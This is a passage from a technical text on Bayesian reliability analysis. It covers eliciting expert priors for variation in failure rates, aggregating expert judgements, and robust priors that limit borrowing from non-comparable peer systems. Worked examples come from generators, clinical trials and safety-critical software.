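The scale rule in the last section needs only one number from the owner, the largest factor by which a system could plausibly differ from the median. An engineer who has looked after such machines for years can usually say more, including how sure they are of that factor. Statisticians use the term "elicitation" for turning this knowledge into a probability distribution.

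The analyst should ask engineers about quantities they see, such as ratios between failure rates or the number of machines in a fleet that give trouble, and calculate τ from their answers. Asking for τ directly rarely works, because nobody has observed a standard deviation of log-odds.

### Questions an engineer can answer

Three questions are usable. The last column gives the answer that corresponds to a τ of 0.70.

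| Question | How to get τ | Answer if τ = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 100 generators by true failure rate. How many times the rate of the fifth-best is the rate of the fifth-worst? | ln(ratio)/3.29 | 10 |
| You learn one generator's true rate. By what factor, up or down, could a second one differ from it, with 90% certainty? | ln(factor)/2.33 | 5.1 |
| Ten generators average one failure each over some period. How many of the ten will fail at least once? | By numerical calculation | 5.5 |

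The first question specifies a rank because the gap between the worst and best machines grows with the size of the fleet. With a τ of 0.70, the worst machine typically has about 9 times the failure rate of the best in a fleet of ten, and about 33 times in a fleet of a hundred.

The divisor in the second row assumes that the expert knows little about the group's average. An expert who knows the average well will expect the second generator's failure rate to be near it, whatever the first one's rate, and the divisor then falls towards 1.64. A factor of 5 could therefore mean a τ anywhere from 0.69 to 0.98. The analyst can avoid this ambiguity by asking about two generators picked at random, before the expert learns anything about either. The expert estimates the ratio of the higher failure rate to the lower, choosing a value that is as likely to be too high as too low. Dividing the natural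 logarithm of that ratio by 0.95 gives τ, so a ratio of 2 means a τ of 0.73.

The question about ten generators is the easiest to answer and the least informative. If the machines were identical, an average of 6.3 would fail at least once. A larger spread concentrates the failures in fewer machines, but the number that fail falls slowly. An answer of six corresponds to a τ of about 0.4 and an answer of five to a τ of about 1, so this question is useful only for checking the other answers.

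### From one answer to a prior

Suppose the expert judges that the 95th-percentile generator fails ten times as often as the 5th-percentile one. On the log scale these two lie 1.645 standard deviations above and below the median, or 3.29 apart, so

τ = ln(10)/3.29 = 0.70

Ten is a believable ratio, since the ends of Kelly and Atwood's 90% interval for losses of outside power differ by the same factor.

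Using 0.70 as a fixed value would treat the expert's guess as certain, so the analyst also asks how far off it could be. Say the expert thinks the true ratio is equally likely to be above or below 10 and sees a 5% chance that it exceeds 40. A ratio of worse to better can't be less than 1, so the analyst gives the ratio minus one a lognormal distribution. Its median is 9 and its 95th percentile is 39. The logarithms of these are 2.20 and 3.66, which makes the standard deviation 0.89. Converting the ratios to τ gives the prior:

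| Point in the expert's distribution | Ratio | τ |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 3.1 | 0.34 |
| Median | 10 | 0.70 |
| 95th percentile | 40 | 1.12 |

The half-normal prior with scale 1.0, the earlier starting point for failure probabilities, has nearly the same median (0.67), but its 90% range is wider, from 0.06 to 1.96. The expert's prior makes both near-identical machines and very large differences between machines much less probable.

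The analyst then has to tell the expert what this prior implies, because the expert stated only part of it. The lower ratio of 3.1, for instance, came from the lognormal shape. If the median generator fails on 1% of starts, the prior implies that one generator in ten lies outside the range from 0.3% to 3.4%. The prior also determines how much a peer's failures would change the estimate for the target. For the earlier owner who expected 0.1% and saw a peer fail 4 times in 200 starts, a ratio of 10 raises the target's central estimate to 0.95%. A ratio of 3.1 would raise it to 1.3%, and a ratio of 40 to 0.6%. An expert who finds these results absurd should revise their answer. The analyst should present the results as a hypothetical case, before the expert hears about any real failure.

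### A three-stage interview

Ren, Oakley and Stevens (2018), in *Incorporating Genuine Prior Information about Between-Study Heterogeneity*, designed an interview of this kind for medical reviews with few trials. In submissions to NICE, which assesses treatments for the health service in England, they had found 24 network meta-analyses (which compare several treatments at once) where companies used only a model in which the true effects do not vary between trials. For 17 of these, the companies' stated reason was a shortage of data, which is not evidence that τ is zero.

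Their interview concerns the ratio R between the 97.5th and 2.5th percentiles of the true treatment effects, expressed for example as odds ratios. These percentiles are 3.92 standard deviations apart, so τ = ln(R)/3.92. An R of 10 then means a τ of 0.59 instead of 0.70, and the analyst must record which percentiles the expert had in mind. The interview runs as follows:

1. The facilitator asks whether the expert is certain that the true effects are identical in all the trials, leaving chance aside. If so, τ is zero.
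2. If not, the facilitator asks for the largest plausible value of R. An expert who can't name one gets Turner and colleagues' general prior from Cochrane reviews.
3. The facilitator divides the range from 1 to that maximum into equal bins, and the expert distributes chips among them. With 20 chips, each stands for a probability of 5%, so five chips between 2 and 3 mean a 25% chance that R lies there. If the expert can't do this, the facilitator uses the Cochrane prior, cut off at the expert's maximum.

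Software then fits a gamma or lognormal distribution to R − 1 and converts it to a prior for τ. The expert sees the resulting probabilities that τ is low (up to 0.1), moderate (0.1 to 0.5), high (0.5 to 1) or extreme (above 1).

Ren and colleagues tried the method on four trials of treatments for severe ulcerative colitis. With a uniform prior for τ from 0 to 5, the analysis gave an 87% probability that τ was above 1. The 95% interval for the odds ratio of bowel removal with ciclosporin compared with placebo ran from almost 0 to 1.46. With the elicited prior, the interval was 0.03 to 0.47. The two models fit the data about equally well by a standard measure, so the difference came from the prior. One of the paper's authors acted as the expert, so the example shows how much an expert's answers can affect the result but doesn't test whether clinicians can give good answers.

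For failure rates, the interview needs two changes. First, if R may be large, each bin should cover the same ratio (1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8 and so on) rather than the same width. With ten bins of equal width and a maximum of 100, the first bin would cover everything from complete pooling to a τ of about 0.6. Second, the labels need changing because they come from experience with treatment effects. By those labels, the spread in all three nuclear examples in the last section would be high or extreme, and an engineer who hears either word may lower a sensible answer.

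### Agreement after discussion

An owner who asks several engineers has to combine their answers. The Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, is a set of documents, templates and software for reaching one distribution through discussion. Its website lists the interview by Ren and colleagues among related methods for which SHELF has no template.

*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) describes the steps of SHELF. The facilitator first trains the experts on a practice problem and asks about their expertise, their interests in the outcome and the evidence they are relying on. Working alone, each expert then gives a minimum, a maximum, a median and two quartiles. The facilitator fits a distribution to each expert's answers and shows the group all the distributions, and the experts discuss why they differ. Finally,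 the group chooses a single distribution to represent what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion, so the experts don't have to give up their own opinions.

The discussion can reveal that the experts were thinking of different machines. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* warns that experts may disagree because they draw on different populations, and recommends that the combined distribution reflect this. If one engineer puts the ratio at 3 and another at 30, the first may know only well-kept hospital generators and the second a mixed fleet on building sites. The owner then has to decide which fleet the target belongs to, or add a covariate for maintenance.

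### Weights earned on questions with known answers

In Roger Cooke's classical model, the experts answer the questions that matter to the owner and a set of calibration questions from their field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. They typically give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each question, with no discussion stage. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) describes the two scores the analyst calculates from the answers.

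Statistical accuracy, also called calibration, is a p-value, the probability of a mismatch at least as large as the observed one if the expert's percentiles were right. An accurate expert's 90% intervals should miss about one true value in ten. Such an expert would miss seven or more out of ten only about once in 110,000 times, but would miss three or more 7% of the time, so only severe overconfidence can be detected with ten questions. The second score, informativeness, is higher for narrower distributions. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts whose accuracy falls below a threshold get no weight.

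The analyst then takes the weighted average of the experts' distributions. Averaging the ends of their intervals instead can give a range that the experts consider very unlikely. For example, if one expert's 90% interval for the ratio is 2 to 3 and another's is 20 to 30, averaging the ends gives 11 to 16.5.

For an owner who wants to know about τ, the best calibration questions would be about how much failure rates vary, and published reliability databases can supply them. For example, an expert who hasn't seen the German transformer data could estimate the ratio of the 95th to the 5th percentile of the failure rate, which was 17 in the hierarchical analysis.

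### Whether the weights help on new questions

In 32 of 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, performance weights scored better than equal weights on the calibration questions. This is weak evidence, since the same questions had determined the weights. Robert Clemen raised this objection and proposed a stricter test, in which the analyst leaves out one question, calculates the weights from the rest and scores the result on the omitted question. Performance weights scored better in 9 of the 14 studies he examined, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng extended the test to 28 studies and found a significant advantage for performance weights, but it was no longer significant when they enlarged the set to 40.

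Colson and Cooke reply that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Each omission shifts weight away from the experts who did well on the omitted question. In their example, one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the two have equal weight and their average forecast is 50%. If the analyst leaves out one tail, the first expert gets four times the second's weight, and the weighted average puts the chance of tails at only 32%.

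They therefore calculated the weights from 80% of the questions and scored the result on the remaining 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights scored better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen with a probability of 0.001 if the two methods were equally good. When the scores were averaged over training sets of all sizes, performance weights scored better in 23 studies. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) repeated the 80% test on 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights scored better in 42.

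Most of this advantage comes from narrower distributions. On the held-out questions in the 49 studies, the average statistical accuracy was 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights. Performance weights scored higher overall because the combined score, which the developer of the classical model chose, multiplies accuracy by informativeness. A different measure also gives them some support, since averaging the experts' medians equally gave errors 1.65 times as large as those of the performance-weighted medians. But an owner who mainly fears ruling out a large spread by mistake has reason to prefer equal weights, which are less precise but have better coverage.

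Williams and colleagues compared the classical model with SHELF, using three neurologists and ten questions about motor neurone disease. The classical model's medians were closest to the truth, with a mean squared error of 14.7, against 18.8 for SHELF and 26.6 for equal weights. SHELF did best on two scores based on the whole distribution. The comparison can't settle much, because the experts answered the questions a second time for SHELF, after seeing the first answers, and the classical model's weights came from leaving out one question at a time, a procedure Cooke objects to. The weights also depended heavily on which questions were included. One neurologist received no weight, but would have received the largest, 0.45, without the four questions that asked for cases per 100,000 people instead of percentages.

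An owner with three engineers and few suitable calibration questions will usually do better with a structured discussion than with performance weights. If there are more experts and ten or more good questions, performance weights are worth calculating and checking against the results from equal weights.

### Intervals that are too narrow

Experts tend to be too sure of their answers. Colson and Cooke (2018) report in *Expert elicitation* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate.

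For their grid-component model, Das and colleagues needed a prior for the voltage at which the trip coils of circuit breakers fail. They sensibly asked an expert for observable points on the failure curve. The expert estimated that 1% of failures occur at or below 25 kilovolts and 95% at or below 175, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 5% of each estimate. The interval for the failure probability at 25 kilovolts is therefore 0.95% to 1.05%. Estimating it that precisely from tests would take about 150,000 coils.

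The curve itself was also fairly inaccurate. A normal distribution through the expert's two points predicts that only about a fifth of coils fail by 80 kilovolts. In the laboratory, engineers applied pulses of increasing voltage, between 20 and 80 kilovolts, until the insulation ruptured. Repeated pulses may have weakened the coils, so the tests probably exaggerate the error, but an interval of plus or minus 5% allowed for almost no error.

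Asking for the extremes first, as SHELF does, makes an expert less likely to settle on a best guess and add a small margin. The analyst can then ask the expert to explain how the true ratio could turn out to be twice the stated maximum. If the expert can do this easily, the maximum is too low. Discussion alone is not a reliable way to correct overconfidence, because Williams and colleagues found that SHELF distributions tended to be narrower than the others they compared and could not tell whether this reflected knowledge or overconfidence. If calibration questions show that an expert's intervals miss the true value too often, the analyst should widen the prior for τ.

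### Mistaking other uncertainty for spread

An expert asked for "the range of failure probabilities for these generators" may describe how much the machines differ or their own uncertainty about the average. In *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009) similarly distinguish the whole distribution from its mean, and suggest that medical reviews often fail to report the results that matter because they overlook this difference.

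The mistake can reverse the conclusion about a peer's failure. Suppose an expert's uncertainty about the group's average, σ, is 1.5 on the log-odds scale, and the expert thinks the machines differ by a τ of 0.5. The peer with 4 failures in 200 starts then moves the target's estimate by 82% of the gap. If the analyst swaps the two numbers, the estimate moves by only 9%. The prior range for any single generator is the same in both cases, so an expert who sees only that range will not notice the swap.

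To keep the expert from confusing variation between machines (τ) with uncertainty about their average (σ), the analyst asks about each separately. For τ, the analyst asks, "Suppose you knew the average failure probability of a thousand generators of this type exactly. How much would the failure probabilities of individual machines still differ?" For σ, the analyst asks how far that average could be from the expert's best guess.

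Chance can also make identical systems seem to have different failure rates. Suppose ten identical generators each make 200 starts with a failure probability of 2%. The generator with the most failures will typically have 7 and the one with the fewest will have 1, so an engineer who remembers the logbooks may report that the highest failure rate is 7 times the lowest when the true ratio is 1. The analyst should ask what the rates would be over an unlimited number of starts, and whether there are physical reasons for a difference, such as salt air or poor maintenance.

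### Experts who know which peer failed

Owners often consult an expert only after a peer has failed. The expert's answer then already reflects the failure, so the model counts the failure twice when the analyst adds the peer's record. Knowing the outcome can also distort the answer in either direction. For instance, an engineer responsible for the target may decide that the failed machine was always unusual and give far too large a ratio.

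The best protection is to elicit the prior before a failure happens and file it with a date. If the failure has already happened, the owner can look for experts who haven't heard of it and give them the list of known differences between the machines, with names and records removed. SHELF's opening questions about evidence and interests help identify experts who have heard of the failure.

Sometimes every competent expert knows about a recent failure that could bias their estimate of how much failure rates vary. The analyst can then ask how much rates vary in a comparable family of machines with no well-known recent failure, and use that spread for the target's family. If there is no such family, the main analysis should use a prior from past data, with the expert's answer as an alternative. If the alternative changes the decision about the target, a reviewer should ask the expert for reasons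 that would have been just as convincing the week before the failure.

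## Limiting the influence of a peer that may not be comparable

A prior for τ, whether from past data or from an expert, assumes that every system in the group belongs there. If one doesn't, a normal population distribution still pulls its estimate towards the group's average. Among systems with equally precise records, each estimate moves the same fraction of its distance to the average, so the estimate for the system furthest from the average moves the most.

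Suppose a typical peer generator fails on 2% of starts, and the owner sets τ to 0.5. The target has failed twice in 2,000 starts, or 0.1%. The model raises the target's estimated failure probability to about 0.4%, even though a record so far from the others may well mean that the target is a different kind of machine. The model would likewise underestimate the failure probability of an unusually bad target, which is the more dangerous mistake.

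Zhou and Ji point out that a population distribution with heavier tails, such as a t-distribution, shrinks the estimates for extreme systems less. A t-distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same scale gives an estimate of only about 0.15% for the target. Other remedies require the owner to state how likely the peers are to be comparable, or how far to discount their records.

### The robust mixture prior

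Schmidli and colleagues proposed the robust mixture prior in 2014 as a safeguard for the MAP prior, the prediction for a new system from its peers' records. The mixture combines that prediction with a less informed alternative:

prior for the target = w × (peers' prediction) + (1 − w) × (alternative)

Best, Price and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing efficacy in important subgroups in confirmatory trials*, interpret w as the probability that the peers' results apply to the target, and 1 − w as the probability that they are irrelevant to it. The target's own record then updates the weight from w to w*:

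w*/(1 − w*) = [w/(1 − w)] × [f(record | peers' prediction)/f(record | alternative)]

Here f is the probability of the target's record under each part of the prior. The peers' weight rises if the record is more probable under their part than under the alternative.

Suppose the peers' prediction is a Beta(4, 196) distribution, which has a mean of 2% and is worth 200 starts, and the owner gives it a weight of 50%. The target then makes 500 starts without a failure. At a failure probability of 2%, the owner would expect ten failures, so the clean record conflicts with the peers. Under their prediction, its probability is

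(196 × 197 × 198 × 199)/(696 × 697 × 698 × 699) = 0.64%

If the alternative is a flat Beta(1, 1), every number of failures from 0 to 500 is equally probable, so a clean record has a probability of 1/501, or 0.20%. The prior based on the peers gives a clean record a probability of only 0.64%, but that is still about three times as high. The peers' weight therefore rises to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.20), or 76%, even though the record conflicts with them.

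A Beta(0.5, 49.5) alternative has a mean of 1%, is worth 50 starts and puts much of its probability close to zero. It gives the clean record a probability of 30%, and the peers' weight falls to 2%. The table adds two other records for comparison:

| Target's record | Peers' weight, flat alternative | Estimate | Peers' weight, Beta(0.5, 49.5) | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 failures in 500 | 76% | 0.48% | 2% | 0.10% |
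| 10 failures in 500 | 97% | 2.0% | 76% | 2.0% |
| 50 failures in 500 | 0.3% | 10.2% | 3% | 9.1% |

The flat alternative protects the owner if the target is much worse than its peers, but not if the target is much better. It puts half of its probability on machines that fail on more than half of their starts, which is implausible for a standby generator. It is even less suitable when the target has no record, because its weight then stays at 50%. The predicted chance of failure on the next start would then be 26%, compared with 1.5% if the alternative were Beta(0.5, 49.5).

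### Choosing the alternative

In *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials*, Weru, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues (2024) warn that a very dispersed alternative prior looks harmless but gives the outside data a high weight, an effect known as Lindley's paradox. They also found that the location of the alternative prior can severely affect errors. One common choice for normally distributed data is a unit-information prior, which carries as much information as a single observation.

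The alternative should describe what the owner would believe about the target without the peers' records. For a generator, that might be the range of failure probabilities published for standby engines in general. The owner can check a candidate by calculating which records it makes probable, as above.

Even sensible alternatives can give different answers. A Beta(1, 99) distribution also has a mean of 1%, but it puts less probability near zero, so the estimate after the clean record is 0.18% instead of 0.10%. An owner who wants a low figure could get one by choosing the alternative after seeing the record.

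The weight also has to suit the alternative. *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (2025) argues that a very wide alternative can still work if the analyst chooses its variance and the weight together. In the generator example with the flat alternative, the peers end up with less than half the weight after the clean record only if they started with less than 24%.

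The owner can calculate which weights would change the decision instead of defending one weight. Best and colleagues used this "tipping point" analysis for mepolizumab, an asthma drug tested on 551 adults and only 25 adolescents. The drug halved the rate of attacks in adults. Among the adolescents the rate was a third lower, but the 95% interval ran from 83% lower to 168% higher. With the adults as the peers and a unit-information alternative centred on no effect, their formula gives a tipping point at a prior weight of about 70% on the adult results. Below that weight, the probability that the drug helps adolescents stays under 97.5%.

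The adolescents' data would raise that weight from 70% to 91%, but this is weaker confirmation than it appears, because the increase is mostly due to the alternative being wide. A result identical to the adults' would have multiplied the odds in favour of the adult data by 5.1, and the actual result multiplied them by 4.6. Any result within about 1.8 standard errors of the adults' would have raised the weight. The case for using the adult data therefore depends mainly on the medical reasons to expect a similar effect, which Best and colleagues consider strong.

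### Letting any system be the exception

A robust mixture allows for the possibility that the target does not belong with its peers. The exchangeability–nonexchangeability model, or EXNEX, which Neuenschwander and colleagues proposed in 2016, extends this to every system in the group. Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues (2025), in *How to add baskets to an ongoing basket trial with information borrowing*, write it out for cancer trials. In the notation used here, each system's log-odds of failure θᵢ has two possible sources:

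with probability πᵢ: θᵢ ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

with probability 1 − πᵢ: θᵢ ~ Normal(mᵢ, νᵢ²)

A system from the first line shares μ and τ with the group, while a system from the second has its own prior. If a failed peer seems not to belong to the group, its record has less influence on μ and τ, and therefore on the target's estimated failure probability. The model doesn't drop the peer, and it applies the same rule to peers that did well.

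Analysts usually set πᵢ to 0.5 because they know little about which systems belong. For the separate prior, Neuenschwander and colleagues suggest starting from a plausible guess ρᵢ for the system's true rate:

mᵢ = log[ρᵢ/(1 − ρᵢ)] and νᵢ² = 1/ρᵢ + 1/(1 − ρᵢ)

This works reasonably well for tumour response rates, where a guess of 30% gives a νᵢ of 2.2, but it makes the prior far too wide for rare failures. A guess of 1% gives a νᵢ of about 10, which implies a 32% chance that the generator fails on more than half its starts and an 18% chance that it fails less than once in a million starts. An owner whose best guess is 1% would believe neither, and should choose a much smaller νᵢ based on the range seen in comparable machines.

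### Commensurate priors and fixed discounts

A commensurate prior, which Hobbs and colleagues introduced in 2011, centres the target directly on the peer:

θ_target ~ Normal(θ_peer, 1/κ)

The parameter κ measures how closely the two systems agree. It has its own prior, so a large gap between the records makes small values of κ more probable and reduces the peer's influence. With a single peer and a flat prior on the group mean, this method is equivalent to the hierarchical model with 1/κ = 2τ², so a τ of 0.5 corresponds to a κ of 2. When the target's record is short, it therefore has the same weakness as the hierarchical model with an uncertain τ.

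Fixed down-weighting, the power prior described earlier, avoids estimating agreement at all. With a discount a₀ chosen in advance, x failures in n starts become a beta prior:

Beta(a + a₀x, b + a₀(n − x))

Here a and b describe what the owner believed before seeing the peers. If both are close to zero and the peers had 4 failures in 200 starts, a discount of 0.5 gives an estimate of 0.33% after the target's 500 starts without a failure. A discount of 0.1 gives 0.08%. The peers get the same weight even if the target fails 50 times in those 500 starts, in which case a discount of 0.5 gives 8.7% instead of the raw 10%.

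A fixed discount lets a reviewer see its effect before any data arrive. Mixtures and commensurate priors usually do better when the records clearly conflict, but they have more settings to justify. They also give less protection against moderate conflict, because the target's record then doesn't differ enough from the peers' records to show that the peers don't apply.

### Whether borrowing leads to better decisions

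The debate over whether these methods help has mostly concerned basket trials. Berry and colleagues (2013) used simulations to argue for hierarchical models in cancer trials with several patient groups. In the same year, Freidlin and Korn questioned the benefit, because a handful of groups provides little information about whether to borrow. Daniells and colleagues report that several later simulation studies found that borrowing can increase power (the chance of detecting a drug that works), but can also increase the type I error rate (the chance of declaring a useless drug effective) if the drug works in only some groups.

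*Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* (Kopp‐Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth, 2019) proved that this trade-off is unavoidable for many standard tests. Its example is a trial of 40 children that uses results from 40 adults, 12 of whom responded to the drug. The drug counts as ineffective if no more than 20% of children would respond. Without the adult data, the trial succeeds if at least 13 children respond, and a drug with a true response rate of 20% has a 4.3% chance of reaching that number.

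A robust mixture with equal weights lowers the threshold from 13 responders to 12. If the true response rate is 35%, the chance of success rises from 69% to 79%. But the false-positive rate also rises, to 8.8%. An analyst who ignored the adults and required 12 responders would get the same two figures. Restoring the 5% limit on false positives moves the threshold back to 13 and removes the gain in power.

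The general proof follows the same reasoning. The adult results are fixed before the children's trial begins, so any method of borrowing amounts to a list of which children's results count as success. For many common tests, statisticians know which list gives the most power at a given error rate. No use of the adult data can improve on that list, even if the method adapts to disagreement between the groups. A gain would be possible if the adult results were also random and came from the same distribution as the children's, but then the two groups would in effect belong to one trial.

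Kopp‐Schneider and colleagues argue that strict control of type I error is the wrong requirement if the outside evidence is relevant, not that analysts should stop borrowing. Their reason is that a trial has only one true response rate, and the evidence may show which rates are plausible. Analysts can instead average the error rate over the plausible response rates.

The effect of lowering the threshold from 13 to 12 depends on how probable each possible response rate is. Suppose the drug's true response rate is either 20% or 35%. If the adult data give the 35% rate a probability of 80%, lowering the threshold reduces the overall chance of a wrong decision from 26% to 18%. If that probability is only 20%, the same change raises the chance of a wrong decision from 10% to 11%.

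Both mistakes count equally in these figures. Even in the favourable case, the stricter threshold is better if a false positive is more than about ten times as bad as a missed success. An owner deciding whether to trust a hospital's only backup generator may well be in that position, since accepting an unreliable machine can be far worse than further testing a good one.

Daniells and colleagues propose a compromise: set the success threshold so that the type I error rate, averaged over several possible scenarios, stays within its limit. Clinicians can give more weight to scenarios they consider likely or in which an error would be especially harmful. Analysts usually calibrate the threshold only for the scenario in which the drug works in no basket, which leaves the error rate uncontrolled if the drug works in some. The average can stay within the limit even if the error rate in one scenario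 is high, so analysts should also report the rate for each scenario.

In *Bayesian methods*, the planners of TIGRIS, a sepsis trial, accept that their informative prior gives a treatment with no effect more than a 5% chance of appearing beneficial, and acknowledge that a stricter threshold would cancel the gain in power.

### What trials and regulators do

Published trials rarely give enough detail for readers to judge the borrowing. *Uptake of Bayesian robust information borrowing in Phase II clinical trials* (Weru, Calderazzo and colleagues, 2026) found 37 mid-stage trials that used these methods. Of these, 23 borrowed data from outside the trial, and the most common method among them was fixed down-weighting, used in nine. Of the 14 that borrowed between parts of the same trial, ten used a hierarchical model.

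Only four of the 12 trials with fixed down-weighting explained how the discount was chosen. One of them, ODYSSEY, a trial of HIV treatment in children, used the opinions of 13 experienced paediatricians. Seven of the 11 trials with hierarchical models gave no details about the between-group spread. The other four used an inverse-gamma prior, which Gelman criticised for cases where its parameters are near zero. Six trials used a robust mixture. Three of these gave the outside data a weight of 0.5, and the others used 0.1, 0.9 and 0.95. Three of the six did not explain the choice of weight, and only three fully specified the alternative.

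Such omissions can hide large differences. With a flat alternative, raising the starting weight from 0.1 to 0.9 raises the estimate for the generator with 500 clean starts from 0.30% to 0.56%. A search update in July 2026 found nine more trials, and their reporting was no better.

The US Food and Drug Administration sets out its views in *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a non-binding draft from January. The agency requested comments by 13 March in a Federal Register notice (2026), and Weru and colleagues still describe the document as a draft in their review.

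The draft says that the usual one-sided 2.5% limit on false positives may not suit a trial that borrows outside data. If the sponsor and the agency agree to drop the limit, they can judge the design by its average performance over plausible effects, including pessimistic ones. The sponsor has to specify the prior in advance, justify the relevance of the outside data and simulate what happens if the new results conflict with those data. The FDA also says that when a drug already tested in adults is tested in children, the adult results often need to be discounted, because otherwise they alone could meet the criteria for success, whatever happened in the children's trial.

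In Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026), several trial experts welcomed the draft, but the epidemiologist Sander Greenland worried that it could let researchers massage their data in favour of a particular outcome. The requirement to fix the prior in advance partly addresses this concern, but the sponsor may already know the outside results when choosing which to include.

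*Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls* (Chiam, König and Posch, 2026) shows how easily this can happen. Suppose three earlier trials had response rates of 15%, 20% and 25% among patients who did not receive the new drug. Leaving out the last trial, perhaps because it is old, lowers the average from 20% to 17.5% and makes the new drug look better. As with excluded generators, it also makes the remaining trials look more alike. In the paper's simulations, robust mixtures did not remove this bias. To guard against it, draft guidance from the UK medicines regulator in 2025 requires sponsors to specify and lock the set of outside patients in advance.

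## Bounds for assessors who cannot state a full prior

Robust mixtures and discounts limit the influence of an unsuitable peer, but the analyst must still supply a complete prior distribution. An assessor of safety-critical software may be able to defend only one or two statements about its failure probability. The way a company develops and tests its software might justify 80% confidence that this probability is below 1 in 10,000, but would hardly justify choosing a beta distribution or taking any view on how high the probability is if it exceeds that figure.

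Conservative Bayesian inference uses only the statements that the assessor can defend. Many priors fit these statements, and each gives a different posterior after the same test results. The analyst finds the prior with the least favourable posterior and reports that posterior. Any other prior that fits the statements would give at least as much confidence.

### How the worst case works

Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, review the simplest case, which has no peers. The assessor has confidence θ that the failure probability is at most ε, and wants to claim that it is at most p, a less demanding value. After n demands without a failure, the lowest confidence in the claim is

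θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The worst prior puts all its probability on two points. It places the favourable part, θ, at ε, the highest value the assessor's statement allows, where a clean record supports it least. It places the rest just above p, where the software does not meet the claim but is more likely to produce a clean record than it would be at any higher value.

Suppose the assessor is 80% confident that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000 and wants to claim only that it is below 1 in 1,000. The worst-case confidence in that claim rises to 86% after 500 demands without a failure and 96% after 2,000. An assessor who assumed that software missing the target fails on 1% of demands would reach 99.8% after 500, but the extra confidence would come entirely from that assumption.

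### Clean records from earlier products

Software companies often argue that a new product is safe because they built it the same way as earlier ones that never failed. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018), in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, turn this argument into a worst-case bound. They study the claim that software is "perfect", meaning it will never fail however long it runs. This claim is useful for protection systems that fail only if both of two channels fail. Under an independence condition, such a system's failure probability is at most one channel's failure probability multiplied by the probability that the other is not perfect.

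The theorem assumes that each product fails independently from one demand to the next, and that the products' failure probabilities are independent draws from one population distribution. That distribution can have any shape, as long as it gives some probability to a failure probability of exactly zero. Every product must have handled the same number of demands without a failure, but if the numbers differ, the assessor can use the smallest.

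The assessor then states beliefs about what share of the development process's products are fault-free and what share have faults but would still pass the test. Zhao and colleagues call the second share R. It matters because the assessor cannot distinguish these faulty products from fault-free ones by their clean records. The theorem gives the greatest doubt about the process that could remain after the clean records, whatever the rest of the prior is.

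In one numerical example, the assessor gives a 5% probability that fewer than 90% of products are fault-free, 5% that the share is between 90% and 99%, and 90% that it is higher. The assessor is also certain that R is below 0.95%, and 95% sure that it is at least 0.9%. Clean records from ten products lower the probability that fewer than 90% are fault-free from 5% to at most 2.1%, and clean records from fifty lower it to 0.05%. In the worst case, a product passes 90.95% of the time if it comes from a poor process and 99.9% of the time if it comes from a good one. The probability of ten passes in a row is then 39% under the poor process and 99% under the good one.

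The result depends heavily on the upper limit for R. If the assessor raises only that limit, to 9.99%, ten clean products increase the doubt from 5% to 5.2%. A process could then make just under 90% fault-free products and have nearly all the others pass too, so its records would be cleaner than those of the good process. Few assessors could honestly say that R lies between 0.9% and 0.95%. Zhao and colleagues describe their numbers as illustrative and accept that beliefs about R are hard to state.

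Adding products reduces the doubt much more than lengthening their records, as Littlewood and Wright also found with their full priors. In a simpler version of the model, where every faulty product fails once in 1,000 demands, going from ten products to fifty cuts the doubt from 2.1% to 0.05%, while giving each of the ten products a hundred times as many demands leaves it at 2.1%. Few companies have fifty comparable products, but a component installed in many similar plants could provide that many records.

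### Claims of "no worse than before"

Sometimes the only peer is an earlier version of the target, or the same system in its previous environment. Under IEC 61508, an international safety standard, past operation counts as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use are identical. Salako and colleagues consider this too strict, because a small change rarely makes a system much less reliable. They propose that the assessor instead state a probability that the target is no worse than the peer.

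An engineer might base that probability on the removal of known defects, an added safety monitor, or earlier tests under harsher conditions than the target will meet. None of these justifies a probability of 100%. Repairs, for example, sometimes introduce new faults, and the history of similar repairs can help the engineer judge how much doubt to allow.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, use such a claim for an autonomous vehicle that has driven in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer. The vehicle is unchanged, but it will meet a different mix of traffic scenarios. The assessor states three beliefs:

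- With 80% confidence, the failure probability per scenario in winter is at most 1 in 10,000.
- With 80% confidence, the same is true in summer.
- With 90% confidence, the summer failure probability is no higher than the winter one.

The third belief is based on the share of adverse scenarios, which is 14% in winter and 9% in summer. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give no rule for turning that difference into a probability of 90%.

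The claim is that the vehicle fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the reported worst-case confidence in this claim is 0.844 without winter evidence and about 0.899 with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. The winter scenarios raise confidence as much as about 120 more summer scenarios would, a ratio of roughly eight to one. These figures come from a worked example, not from road tests.

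They may also be too high. The paper omits its proof. Confidence is also lower under the worst prior that Salako and colleagues derived for beliefs of this form, at about 0.83 without the winter record and 0.85 with it.

### Why the gain levels off

That prior also shows why more winter driving eventually stops helping. It divides the probability among four situations:

| Winter failure probability | Summer failure probability | Prior probability | Effect of a long clean winter record |
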